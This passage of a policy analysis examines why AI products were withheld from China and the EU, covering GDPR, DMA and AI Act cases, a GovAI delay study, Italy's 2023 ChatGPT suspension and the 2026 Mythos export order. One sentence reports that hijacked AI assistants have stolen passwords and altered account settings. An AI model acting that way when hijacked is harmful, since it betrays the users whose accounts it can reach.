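Content rules don't keep every foreign company out of China, since Apple and Samsung both found a way to comply. They are a much greater obstacle for a frontier developer, whose main product is a chatbot that will discuss almost anything. The developer would have to build a version that gave approved answers about Chinese politics, and then defend it to its own employees and to American politicians. This is technically possible, but the developer might well decide that the Chinese market wasn't worth it. In that case it would be staying out by choice, but because of the content rules.

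Licensing is a weaker cause. A local partner can hold the telecoms licence, and the pilot scheme may eventually make a partner unnecessary for some services. The licence requirement adds delay and gives the authorities another chance to refuse, but it probably wouldn't deter a developer that had accepted every other condition.

American policy doesn't explain why Western models were originally absent from China either. When OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their restrictions, US law didn't generally prohibit selling chatbot access to ordinary Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it withdrew the rule in May before companies had to comply. Separate Treasury rules restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, which could complicate a joint venture. The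 export order of June 2026 showed that Washington could cut off foreign users of particular models, but by then ChatGPT had been unavailable in China for more than three years.

The US government has probably had more influence through what developers expect it to do. American politicians from both parties treat Chinese access to advanced AI as a threat, so a company that opened an office in Beijing could expect congressional hearings and perhaps new restrictions. Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls on China, and selling Claude there would undermine its case.

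The timing also suggests that the Interim Measures were not the original cause. OpenAI left China out when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months before the Measures took effect. In February 2023, *Nikkei Asia* reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, two large Chinese technology companies, not to offer access to ChatGPT. China had blocked Google's search engine and Facebook years earlier under its general internet controls. Even if the government repealed the security assessment in Article 17, it could keep blocking American chatbots under those controls.

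## Which models and features have developers withheld from the EU, and why?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple all sell to customers in every EU country, though OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve mainland China. The companies have usually withheld a single product or feature from Europeans, and usually for weeks or months. They have mostly blamed European regulation, sometimes without naming a law.

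The AI Act's testing duties probably didn't cause the cases before 2025, because those duties began only in August 2025. A company could still have withheld a model in 2024 because it feared the coming rules.

### Google Bard, 2023

Google opened Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT, in the United States and Britain in March 2023. On 10 May it extended access to more than 180 countries and territories, none of them in the EU.

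In June, Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to launch Bard in the EU that week. The DPC is Google's lead regulator under the GDPR because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The DPC replied that it had not had a detailed briefing or seen a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks a service poses to people's personal data. Google postponed the launch and released Bard in the EU on 13 July, after giving users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to report back to the DPC after three months.

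Bard's late EU launch is the best-documented link between a law and a delay, because the regulator confirmed what was missing. Language support explains less of the delay. In May, Bard worked only in English, Japanese and Korean, which might explain leaving out France but not Ireland. The July launch added more than 40 languages, so translation work may have influenced the date.

Bard was available from the start in Britain, which kept a near copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the regulation's wording alone was not an obstacle. The DPC's request for documents before the launch seems to have kept Bard out of the EU at first.

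In December 2023, Google upgraded Bard to a newer model, Gemini Pro, for English speakers in more than 170 countries. Users in the EU and Britain still had Bard, but with the older model until early 2024.

### The Claude web app, 2024

Anthropic opened its chatbot website, Claude.ai, to users in the US and UK in July 2023 and to dozens more countries that October, but didn't open it to people in the EU until May 2024. European businesses could use the underlying model, Claude, sooner, through Amazon's cloud service and through Anthropic's API, which had opened to them earlier in 2024.

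Anthropic does not appear to have given a detailed public reason, and no regulator announced an objection. Data protection law is a plausible cause. A company that runs a consumer chatbot is responsible for the personal data it collects, whereas when it sells API access, the businesses that use the API take on much of that responsibility for their own customers. Italy's data protection authority had forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in spring 2023, which gave a smaller company than OpenAI a reason to be careful.

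Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity and staff at the time doesn't explain why it opened the site to so many other countries first. The AI Act is an even weaker explanation. Under the Commission's later guidelines, offering a model through an API places it on the market just as a chatbot does, so Anthropic would not have escaped any of the Act's model duties by withholding only the website.

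### Meta AI and the multimodal Llama models, from 2024

Meta held back an assistant and a group of models. The assistant, Meta AI, is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta had planned to train its models on public posts by adult users in Europe, and privacy campaigners complained to regulators in 11 countries. Meta paused the training in June 2024 at the DPC's request. It argued that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience", so it would not launch the assistant there yet.

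Meta launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025 as a text-only chatbot, and said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. The GDPR had delayed training on that data, but Meta was able to launch without it. Meta began training on European posts in late May 2025, after the DPC accepted its additional safeguards and a German court refused to block the training.

Meta's other decision is the clearest example of a developer withholding a model. In July 2024, it announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model in the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta did not name a law in its statement, but Axios reported at the time that the company's concern was the GDPR and the use of Europeans' data for training. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* reports the statement alongside the AI Act's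 newly settled deadlines, which makes the Act look like the cause.

Meta's other releases also suggest that the AI Act was not its main reason for withholding models. It kept offering text-only Llama models in the EU, including the largest Llama 3.1 model, released that same month. By Meta's figures, training that model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The vision models Meta withheld two months later were much smaller. If the Act's evaluation duties had been the main concern, Meta would have had more reason to withhold the large text model.

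The data protection explanation fits better, because photographs contain a lot of personal information. But it doesn't by itself explain why Meta was willing to release the models in Britain, which has nearly the same law. According to Axios, Meta said it saw less uncertainty in how British regulators would apply that law.

Meta also had a political motive. In September 2024, it joined Spotify, Ericsson and other companies in an open letter asking European regulators for quicker and more consistent decisions on training data. Withholding a model showed European developers the effect of regulatory uncertainty, because they could not use a model that was free elsewhere. Meta's legal worry could still have been real. It kept the EU exclusion in its licence for Llama 4 in April 2025.

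### Sora and other late OpenAI features, 2024 to 2025

On 9 December 2024, OpenAI released Sora, which generates video from written descriptions, in the United States and most other countries where it offered ChatGPT, but not in the EU, Britain or Switzerland. Sora reached the EU and Britain on 28 February 2025. OpenAI did not sell API access to the model in the meantime, so both the product and the model were unavailable there.

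OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to serve Europe but had to comply with regulation, and that Europeans should generally expect delays. He didn't say which rules were holding up Sora. In *Innovation Gap*, Burke (2025) blamed Europe's "stringent legal landscape" for the absence of Sora and for late launches by Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Bill Echikson, a policy researcher whom Burke interviewed, thought companies were delaying because they were unsure about penalties, but added that they might also be "making a political point about overregulation".

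Britain's exclusion is evidence against the AI Act and the DMA as explanations, because neither applies there. Data protection law applies in both Britain and the EU, and so do copyright rules that differ from America's. Limited capacity is a good alternative explanation. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, and first-day demand was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped creating new accounts. A company that can't serve everyone might well postpone the countries where its lawyers also want more time. In that case, capacity and regulation would both have contributed, and outsiders could not tell how much each did.

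Other OpenAI features reached the EU after shorter delays. Paying ChatGPT users in most countries got Advanced Voice Mode, which allows more natural spoken conversation, in late September 2024, and those in the EU got it on 22 October. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, which some observers suspected was the cause, covers only workplaces and schools and did not apply until February 2025. When OpenAI launched its deep research tool that month, European subscribers waited only a few days. Delays this short look more like final legal checks or staged launches than decisions to withhold features.

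### Apple Intelligence, 2024 to 2025

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) from the beginning. On 21 June 2024, it announced that uncertainty about the law would keep Apple Intelligence out of the EU that year, along with two features that had little to do with AI. One was iPhone Mirroring, which lets people see and control their phone from a Mac. Apple argued that opening its system to rivals, as the DMA requires, could force it to weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the announcement a stunning admission that Apple was using AI to disable competition.

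American users got the first features on 28 October 2024. From the same day, people in the EU could use them on a Mac set to American English, but not on an iPhone or iPad. The features reached iPhones and iPads in the EU on 31 March 2025, in the update that also added French, German, Italian and Spanish.

The difference between Macs and iPhones supports Apple's explanation, because the DMA's rules cover the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Yet the launch coincided with the new languages, and Apple didn't announce any exemption or legal change that removed the obstacle. Although language may explain why Apple was in no hurry in Germany or Italy, it can't explain why an English speaker in Dublin could use the features on a laptop but not on a phone.

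Apple later blamed the DMA for other late features. In September 2025, it told customers that the law was forcing it to make "concerning changes" to its products in Europe (Apple, 2025). That month, Apple launched Live Translation, which translates speech through AirPods earphones, outside the EU. It reached the EU in December, after what Apple described as extra engineering work to comply with the DMA.

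### Siri AI, 2026

On 8 June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that can draw on a person's messages, emails and photos and respond to what is on the screen. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), published the same day, the assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software. EU users would also not get the new app for returning to earlier conversations, the built-in writing tools or the assistant's camera mode. They could not use Siri AI on an Apple Watch either, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it. Developers in the EU could not test the features for their own phone apps.

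Siri AI would still come to Macs and the Vision Pro headset in the EU. Offering the assistant to Mac users there is enough to place Apple's own models on the EU market, so Apple could not have been withholding it from some other devices to avoid the AI Act's duties for models.

#### What the DMA requires

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because they control platforms that many businesses depend on. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, Apple's designation covers the App Store, the Safari browser, and the iPhone and iPad operating systems. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies use the same operating system features as its own services, free of charge. If Siri AI can read a message and then act in another company's app, Apple must offer equivalent access to rival assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, with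 the user's consent.

Apple objected that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" would give any AI system almost unlimited access to a phone. It said a rival assistant could read and send messages, buy things and open files without the user continuing to see and control what it did. Apple pointed out that security researchers have already shown that hijacked AI systems can steal passwords and alter account settings. The company had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants use the same capabilities more safely. It planned to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. Apple said the Commission rejected this and every other proposal it made.

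The Commission replied the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "the decision not to roll out Siri AI in the EU is Apple's", because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Regnier described Apple's plan as a request for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He compared the Commission to a police officer who can't excuse a driver from the speed limit.

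The European Commission later wrote that Apple had made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law "beyond asking for an exemption from the law of 18+ months". Such an exemption might have entrenched Apple in a new market, which the DMA exists to prevent. Regnier had earlier put it slightly differently, saying in remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* that Apple had been "simply unable" to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards.

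#### Who is right about the cause

Apple and the Commission may be describing the same proposal. Apple wanted to launch its own assistant immediately and open the system to others in stages, so Siri AI would have had access that its rivals lacked for up to 18 months. The Commission regards that period as a head start, while Apple sees it as the time it needs to build the safeguards.

The Commission is correct that the DMA does not ban Siri AI, but the law did affect Apple's decision not to launch it on iPhones in the EU. To launch it, Apple would have had to open the same features to rivals or risk a penalty. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, and the Commission had already fined Apple €500 million under the DMA in April 2025 over its App Store rules.

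The best evidence that the gatekeeper rules are the reason is that Siri AI is available in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones. *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (Mayo, 2026) and *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) both link the Mac's inclusion to these rules, which don't cover the Mac's operating system or the headset's. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Siri AI on both Macs and iPhones, so neither law easily explains the difference.

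It is harder to judge whether the Commission's demands are as extreme as Apple claims, because neither side has published the proposals they discussed. The closest public evidence is a parallel case about Google's Android. In January 2026, the Commission began specifying how Google must open Android to AI services that compete with Google's assistant, Gemini. The draft measures from April would let a rival assistant send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, expected a binding decision by 27 July. The drafts support Apple's claim that the Commission wants other assistants to be able to act inside apps, but they don't show that it wants assistants to act without the user's control.

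The Android case also suggests that Apple could have launched Siri AI with partial access for rivals and negotiated the rest. Google was already offering Gemini on phones in Europe while the Commission worked out the technical details, and a decision that only specifies those details carries no fine. Launching this way would still have been risky, because the Commission can open a separate case for non-compliance and had just told Apple that a gradual introduction was unacceptable.

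Apple's security argument has some merit, since an assistant that can read messages and spend money is an attractive target. But Siri AI would face some of the same dangers, and Mac users can already give other companies' software broad access to their files. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect its operating system. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the Trusted System Agent is such a measure and partly about whether Apple may launch before the agent is ready.

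#### Bargaining, language and capacity

Apple has an interest in making the DMA unpopular. In its September 2025 response to the Commission's review of the law, Apple (2025) asked for the DMA to be repealed or, failing that, for an independent agency to take over enforcement. A missing feature puts more pressure on politicians than a consultation response does, and the Siri announcement brought the law to a much larger audience. Markeviciute (2026) wrote in a commentary published with Euronews that the announcement had turned the DMA from a "Brussels bubble debate into a consumer issue".

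Bargaining alone is a weak explanation, because the delay also hurt Apple, which was selling new iPhones in Europe that autumn without their main new software feature. Apple could reasonably accept that harm if it expected the Commission to give way, or if it thought opening the system to rivals would hurt it more over time. Both motives depend on the DMA, so they add to Apple's stated reason without replacing it.

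Language support doesn't explain the gap. Siri AI launched in English on 14 September, and 9to5Mac reported that French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish would follow in October. According to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026), Canadian French was not part of the initial plan. So Apple was preparing the French spoken in France while withholding the assistant from French iPhones. Missing German or Italian support could have justified a delay in some countries, but not in Ireland or Spain.

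A shortage of servers seems unlikely to be why Apple left iPhones out of its European launch of Siri AI. Leaving them out would save a lot of computing power, because some features run on large server models and far more Europeans have iPhones than Macs. But Apple already limits how much people can use these features, and it could have set lower limits in Europe. It launched on iPhones in other large markets, and it offered to do so in Europe if the Commission accepted its 18-month plan, which would make little sense if it lacked the servers.

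#### The position in December 2026

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, spoke by video with Commissioner Virkkunen on 30 June. An EU spokesperson described the talk as "constructive", but Stanciuc (*EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, 2026) found no sign of an agreement. In mid-August, Lefebvre reported that Apple still had no timetable.

Apple released its September software update without Siri AI on European iPhones and iPads. It announced support for more languages on 26 October, but its news page listed no European iPhone launch up to mid-November. The feature therefore still appears to be missing in early December, three months after its release elsewhere. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) noted in June that this delay, unlike the one in 2024, came with no target date.

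The same update also left out Tap to Share, which lets shops exchange receipts and customer details with a nearby phone. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) lists it as unavailable in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Tap to Share isn't an AI model, so counting every feature missing from European iPhones would overstate the effect of AI law.

### The newest frontier models

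None of these cases involves the newest public frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. All three companies already sell chatbots and API access across the EU, so a new model would normally become available there. All four models were therefore probably released in Europe, but not necessarily on the same day as in the United States or with every feature. In 2024, Europeans could use OpenAI's GPT-4o for months before they got the voice mode built on it.

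### The cases compared

| Case | What was missing in the EU | Law most likely involved | Does the stated reason fit? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | Product | GDPR | Yes, the regulator confirmed it | Launched July 2023 |
| Claude web app, 2023–24 | Product; businesses could use the model | Possibly GDPR | No detailed reason given | Launched May 2024 |
| Meta AI, 2024–25 | Product | GDPR | Partly; Meta later launched without the EU data | Limited launch March 2025 |
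| Multimodal Llama, from 2024 | Models | Probably GDPR | Partly; Meta named no law and released them in Britain | Exclusion kept for Llama 4 in 2025 |
| Sora, 2024–25 | Product and model | Unclear | Too vague to test; capacity also fits | Launched February 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | Feature on iPhones and iPads | DMA | Partly; language may have affected the date | Launched March 2025 |
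| Siri AI, 2026 | Feature on iPhones, iPads and watches | DMA | Largely, though Apple could have opened access to rivals | No EU iPhone launch announced by mid-November 2026 |

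## How often are models delayed in Europe, which laws cause it, and what does it cost?

Individual cases are a poor guide to how often Europeans wait for a model, because late launches get more news coverage than punctual ones. The best count is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It is the source of the percentages Smith cited when discussing British delays.

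The researchers listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its release in the US. When a model came late or not at all, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

In the study, 11% of releases reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

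In these percentages, a short delay counts the same as a permanent absence, and a minor model the same as a flagship. The percentages also depend on how one release is defined. Meta's multimodal Llama 3.2 came in two sizes, so a single decision about Europe could appear as two missing models.

The researchers also used the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of model capability, to check whether Europeans had missed the best models. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days in spring 2024, when Claude 3 Opus led the index and Anthropic had not yet opened its chatbot website there. Developers in the EU could still use the model through the API as soon as Americans could.

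Delays in Europe have become rarer, and GovAI found no publicly released model delayed or withheld in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests one reason is that the companies had turned from research organisations into commercial ones, with experienced compliance staff and more reason to sell widely. Regulators had also clarified how data protection law applies to these services. The mix of companies may matter too, because the overall rate falls whenever Meta accounts for a smaller share of releases.

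The 2026 result leaves out models that developers gave only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos. GovAI thought that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation, but it wrote this while the US export order was in force. Washington lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

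### How the causes divide

GovAI counts 68 instances of delay or non-release. It appears to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 (about 41) and 7% of 375 (about 26) add up to roughly that total. A model that Meta withheld from both would then count twice, so the number of models affected could be little more than 40.

The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 instances mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, including shortages of computing power, missing language support and products that weren't ready. The remaining three presumably had no clear main cause.

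If regulation caused the same share of delayed or blocked releases in the EU as it did overall, it affected about 9% of releases there. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) overstates the finding by attributing the whole 11% to data protection rules.

The attributions could overstate or understate the role of regulation. Companies rarely explain a delay in detail. One that wants looser rules, as Meta does, has an incentive to blame regulators for a delay that would have happened anyway, while one negotiating with a regulator may prefer not to mention it. The researchers also chose one primary cause for each delay, although some, such as Sora's, could easily have had two.

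### Why data protection law is the main barrier

GovAI identifies data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers train models on personal data. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of a short list of legal justifications to use such data. A developer can't ask permission from everyone whose name appears on the web, so it usually relies on its "legitimate interests". It then has to show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interests. It must also inform people and let them object. These duties are hard to meet for text copied from billions of web pages, and a developer can't simply delete one person's data from a finished model.

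Britain has nearly the same law but fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. The timing of official guidance offers some support for this explanation. Britain's regulator began publishing provisional views on generative AI in January 2024, while the EU's data protection authorities did not adopt a common opinion on AI models until December 2024.

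Images, audio and real-time video seem to face greater barriers than text, probably because it is harder to remove personal data from them. Software can find and delete many of the names and phone numbers in a document. A photograph may show a recognisable face, a home and several people in the background who never chose to publish anything, and a recording may contain voices that identify people. The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used for identification, so a developer may have to show that its model doesn't use faces or voices to identify people. A live video assistant raises the same problem whenever someone points a camera at a street.

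Factors other than law may explain some of the gap between text and other formats. Video needs far more computing power, and a voice feature needs separate work for each language. Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal Llama models may also account for much of the gap.

### What the study can show about the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model. Its researchers did warn that enforcement could create barriers later, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

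The study had little chance of detecting an effect. The GDPR applied throughout the eight years, but the AI Act's duties for models applied only in the last ten months, and enforcement began after the study ended. If a company held back an earlier model for fear of the coming rules, the researchers could have noticed only if the company had said so publicly.

The first five months of 2026 still provide some evidence, because the four companies already had duties under the Act and released their public models in the EU on time. Duties without penalties evidently didn't keep those models out. Penalties might change that, but developers can also launch in Europe without complying fully. In August, AIAL thought that about 20 required training summaries were missing, and a model released without its summary isn't counted as delayed.

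The study's choice of four companies affects which laws appear in its results. It excludes Apple and Tencent, so it misses Apple's delays over the DMA and Tencent's licence exclusions. Smaller developers might also behave differently, since some can't afford European lawyers and may stay away, while others may launch without studying the rules.

John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design and implement AI rules. Markeviciute reported in July 2026 that the European Parliament was considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI, but that a parallel review of copyright law could create new obstacles. Legislators would also need to know what delays cost in order to weigh them against the aims of such laws, and GovAI did not measure that.

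### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best evidence on the cost of lost access comes from ChatGPT's suspension in Italy in 2023. That March, a security fault let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information over nine hours, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

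On 12 April 2023, the Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to inform people properly, respect the rights of users and non-users, and establish a legal basis for training on users' data (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). Chan (2023) reported that OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April after meeting the regulator's demands.

The suspension gave economists a natural experiment because it came without warning, affected only Italy and was unrelated to economic conditions there. They could compare the change in Italians' work with the change elsewhere over the same weeks, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that Italy would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other countries, so any extra change is due to the suspension.

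### Programmers

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports the best-known result, a fall of about 50% in the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Output here means only the chance that a user published a packaged version of a program on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points, half the usual 2.4%. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only in the first two business days. Those users' total activity on GitHub did not change measurably.

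A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reached a different conclusion. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) still cites the old result as evidence of a significant drop in coding productivity. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) examined the same suspension over a longer period and disagreed with the 2024 study.

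| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four workdays before and four after | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Measure of output | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of code contributions each week |
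| Effect on all users | No significant change | 6.4% fall |
| Effect on less experienced users | Small rise | 15.2% fall |

In the 2024 study, the less experienced users were those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose about two percentage points, from a base of about 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of the time gave beginners faulty code they couldn't easily correct. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They accept that ChatGPT may instead have distracted beginners. More experienced users produced about as much as before, but closed somewhat fewer bug reports and other requests.

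The two studies may disagree about beginners partly because they define them differently. Bonabi and colleagues counted the newest quarter of users as novices, whereas the less experienced group in the other study made up about half of its sample and included people with five years on the site. The newest programmers may have depended on ChatGPT more, but that is a guess. The length of the studies doesn't explain the disagreement, since Bonabi and colleagues got similar results from the first week alone. The effect on beginners remains unsettled.

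The overall fall of 6.4% is also less certain than it looks. Bonabi and colleagues estimated each week separately and found a clear fall in the first week, a weaker one in the fourth and no significant change in the second or third. The fourth week included Tuesday 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but that wouldn't account for people who also took the Monday off.

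The two papers disagree about whether Italians could switch to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues write that no alternative was publicly available. Claude and Bard had not yet launched in the EU, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, still worked in Italy, as did the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Google searches for VPNs also jumped, which suggests that some people got around the block. The studies therefore measured the effect of making AI harder to reach, and a complete loss of access might have had larger effects.

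### Companies and financial analysts

The 2023 working paper by Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices during Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. The researchers classed a company as exposed if ChatGPT could help with many of its workers' tasks. Using similar companies elsewhere in Europe as a comparison, they found that the shares of exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies suffered more. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

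Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules to come, since the work lost in a month without ChatGPT could hardly cost a company 9% of its value. The researchers raise this possibility because the exposed companies' shares had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned.

Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so news about a company would have affected both groups. The analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the suspension, and the drop was larger among those who seemed, from their earlier reports, to have used AI. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between the buying and selling prices of shares widened, a sign that investors had poorer information.

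### Applying the Italian results to delayed launches

All these studies concern ChatGPT in spring 2023, when it was much weaker than later versions and few businesses had built their work around it. Losing a current model could cost a company far more if its staff or software depended on it. But users also have more alternatives now, so the Italian percentages can't simply be scaled up.

A late launch also differs from a suspension because people keep the tools they already have. During the 71 days when people in the EU couldn't use Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's website, they could still use ChatGPT. For most of them, the loss was the difference between the best chatbot and the next best. People could lose more when the delayed product has no close substitute, such as an early video generator.

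Legislators would also have to count what a regulator obtains by holding up a service. In Italy, a month without ChatGPT led OpenAI to introduce age checks to keep out children under 13 and to let people object to the use of their data for training. The Garante announced these as new rights for users and non-users across Europe, which included countries such as France where ChatGPT had stayed available.

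## How did a restricted release and a US export order limit European access in 2026?

GovAI's count of late models leaves out Claude Mythos, because Anthropic has never offered it to the general public. In April 2026 the company limited the first version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations, most of them American. This restriction was largely Anthropic's choice. In June it launched two successors, one of them for the general public, and three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access.

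### The organisations Anthropic chose

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was good at breaking into computer systems. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Such a model can help people repair flaws or exploit them. Anthropic let companies that maintain important software use it first to look for flaws in their own code, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that by 2 June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

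The early partners included Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Schaefer (2026) reported on 12 May, in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against Mythos. The Commission had been asking for access for weeks and had met Anthropic four or five times. According to IAPP, Anthropic also declined to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

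OpenAI was more forthcoming and offered its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now handles OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

That offer is good evidence that the AI Act didn't keep Mythos out of Europe, because the same law applied to both companies and both had signed the EU's code of practice. Britain got access too, although it has no testing statute. Its AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which CMS notes no earlier model had completed.

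Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, thought Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and "bureaucratic drag". The British institute had a record of such testing, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The Decoder also blamed the lack of a European body that could work at the same technical level. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

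Schaefer reports that the White House also opposed wider access to Mythos over security concerns. It is hard to say how many Europeans Anthropic would have given access without that opposition, especially since the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and had reason to avoid another.

The exclusion was easing by early June. Commission officials had planned a visit to San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Free Press Journal lists France and Germany among them. Anthropic also offered ENISA access, and the two began discussing how the agency would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

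### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The export rules don't count permanent US residents as foreign, so the order cut off access for a French engineer in Boston on a temporary work visa, but not for one with a green card.

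Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka says Anthropic had never collected that information, and that a company less concerned about privacy could have cut off far fewer people.

Geo-blocking would have cut off users in Europe but not foreigners in America. Business customers also posed a problem, because an American firm's software might automatically forward requests from overseas staff to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their internal tools for such connections.

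People in both Ohio and Paris lost access to Fable 5 but could still use Anthropic's older models. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, according to Fortune (2026).

A few organisations kept access to Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only two, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed this, and both are American. The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which may be why these organisations kept the older version.

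### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government did not publish the letter. For four days, outside lawyers had to guess at its contents from Anthropic's description, until Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June.

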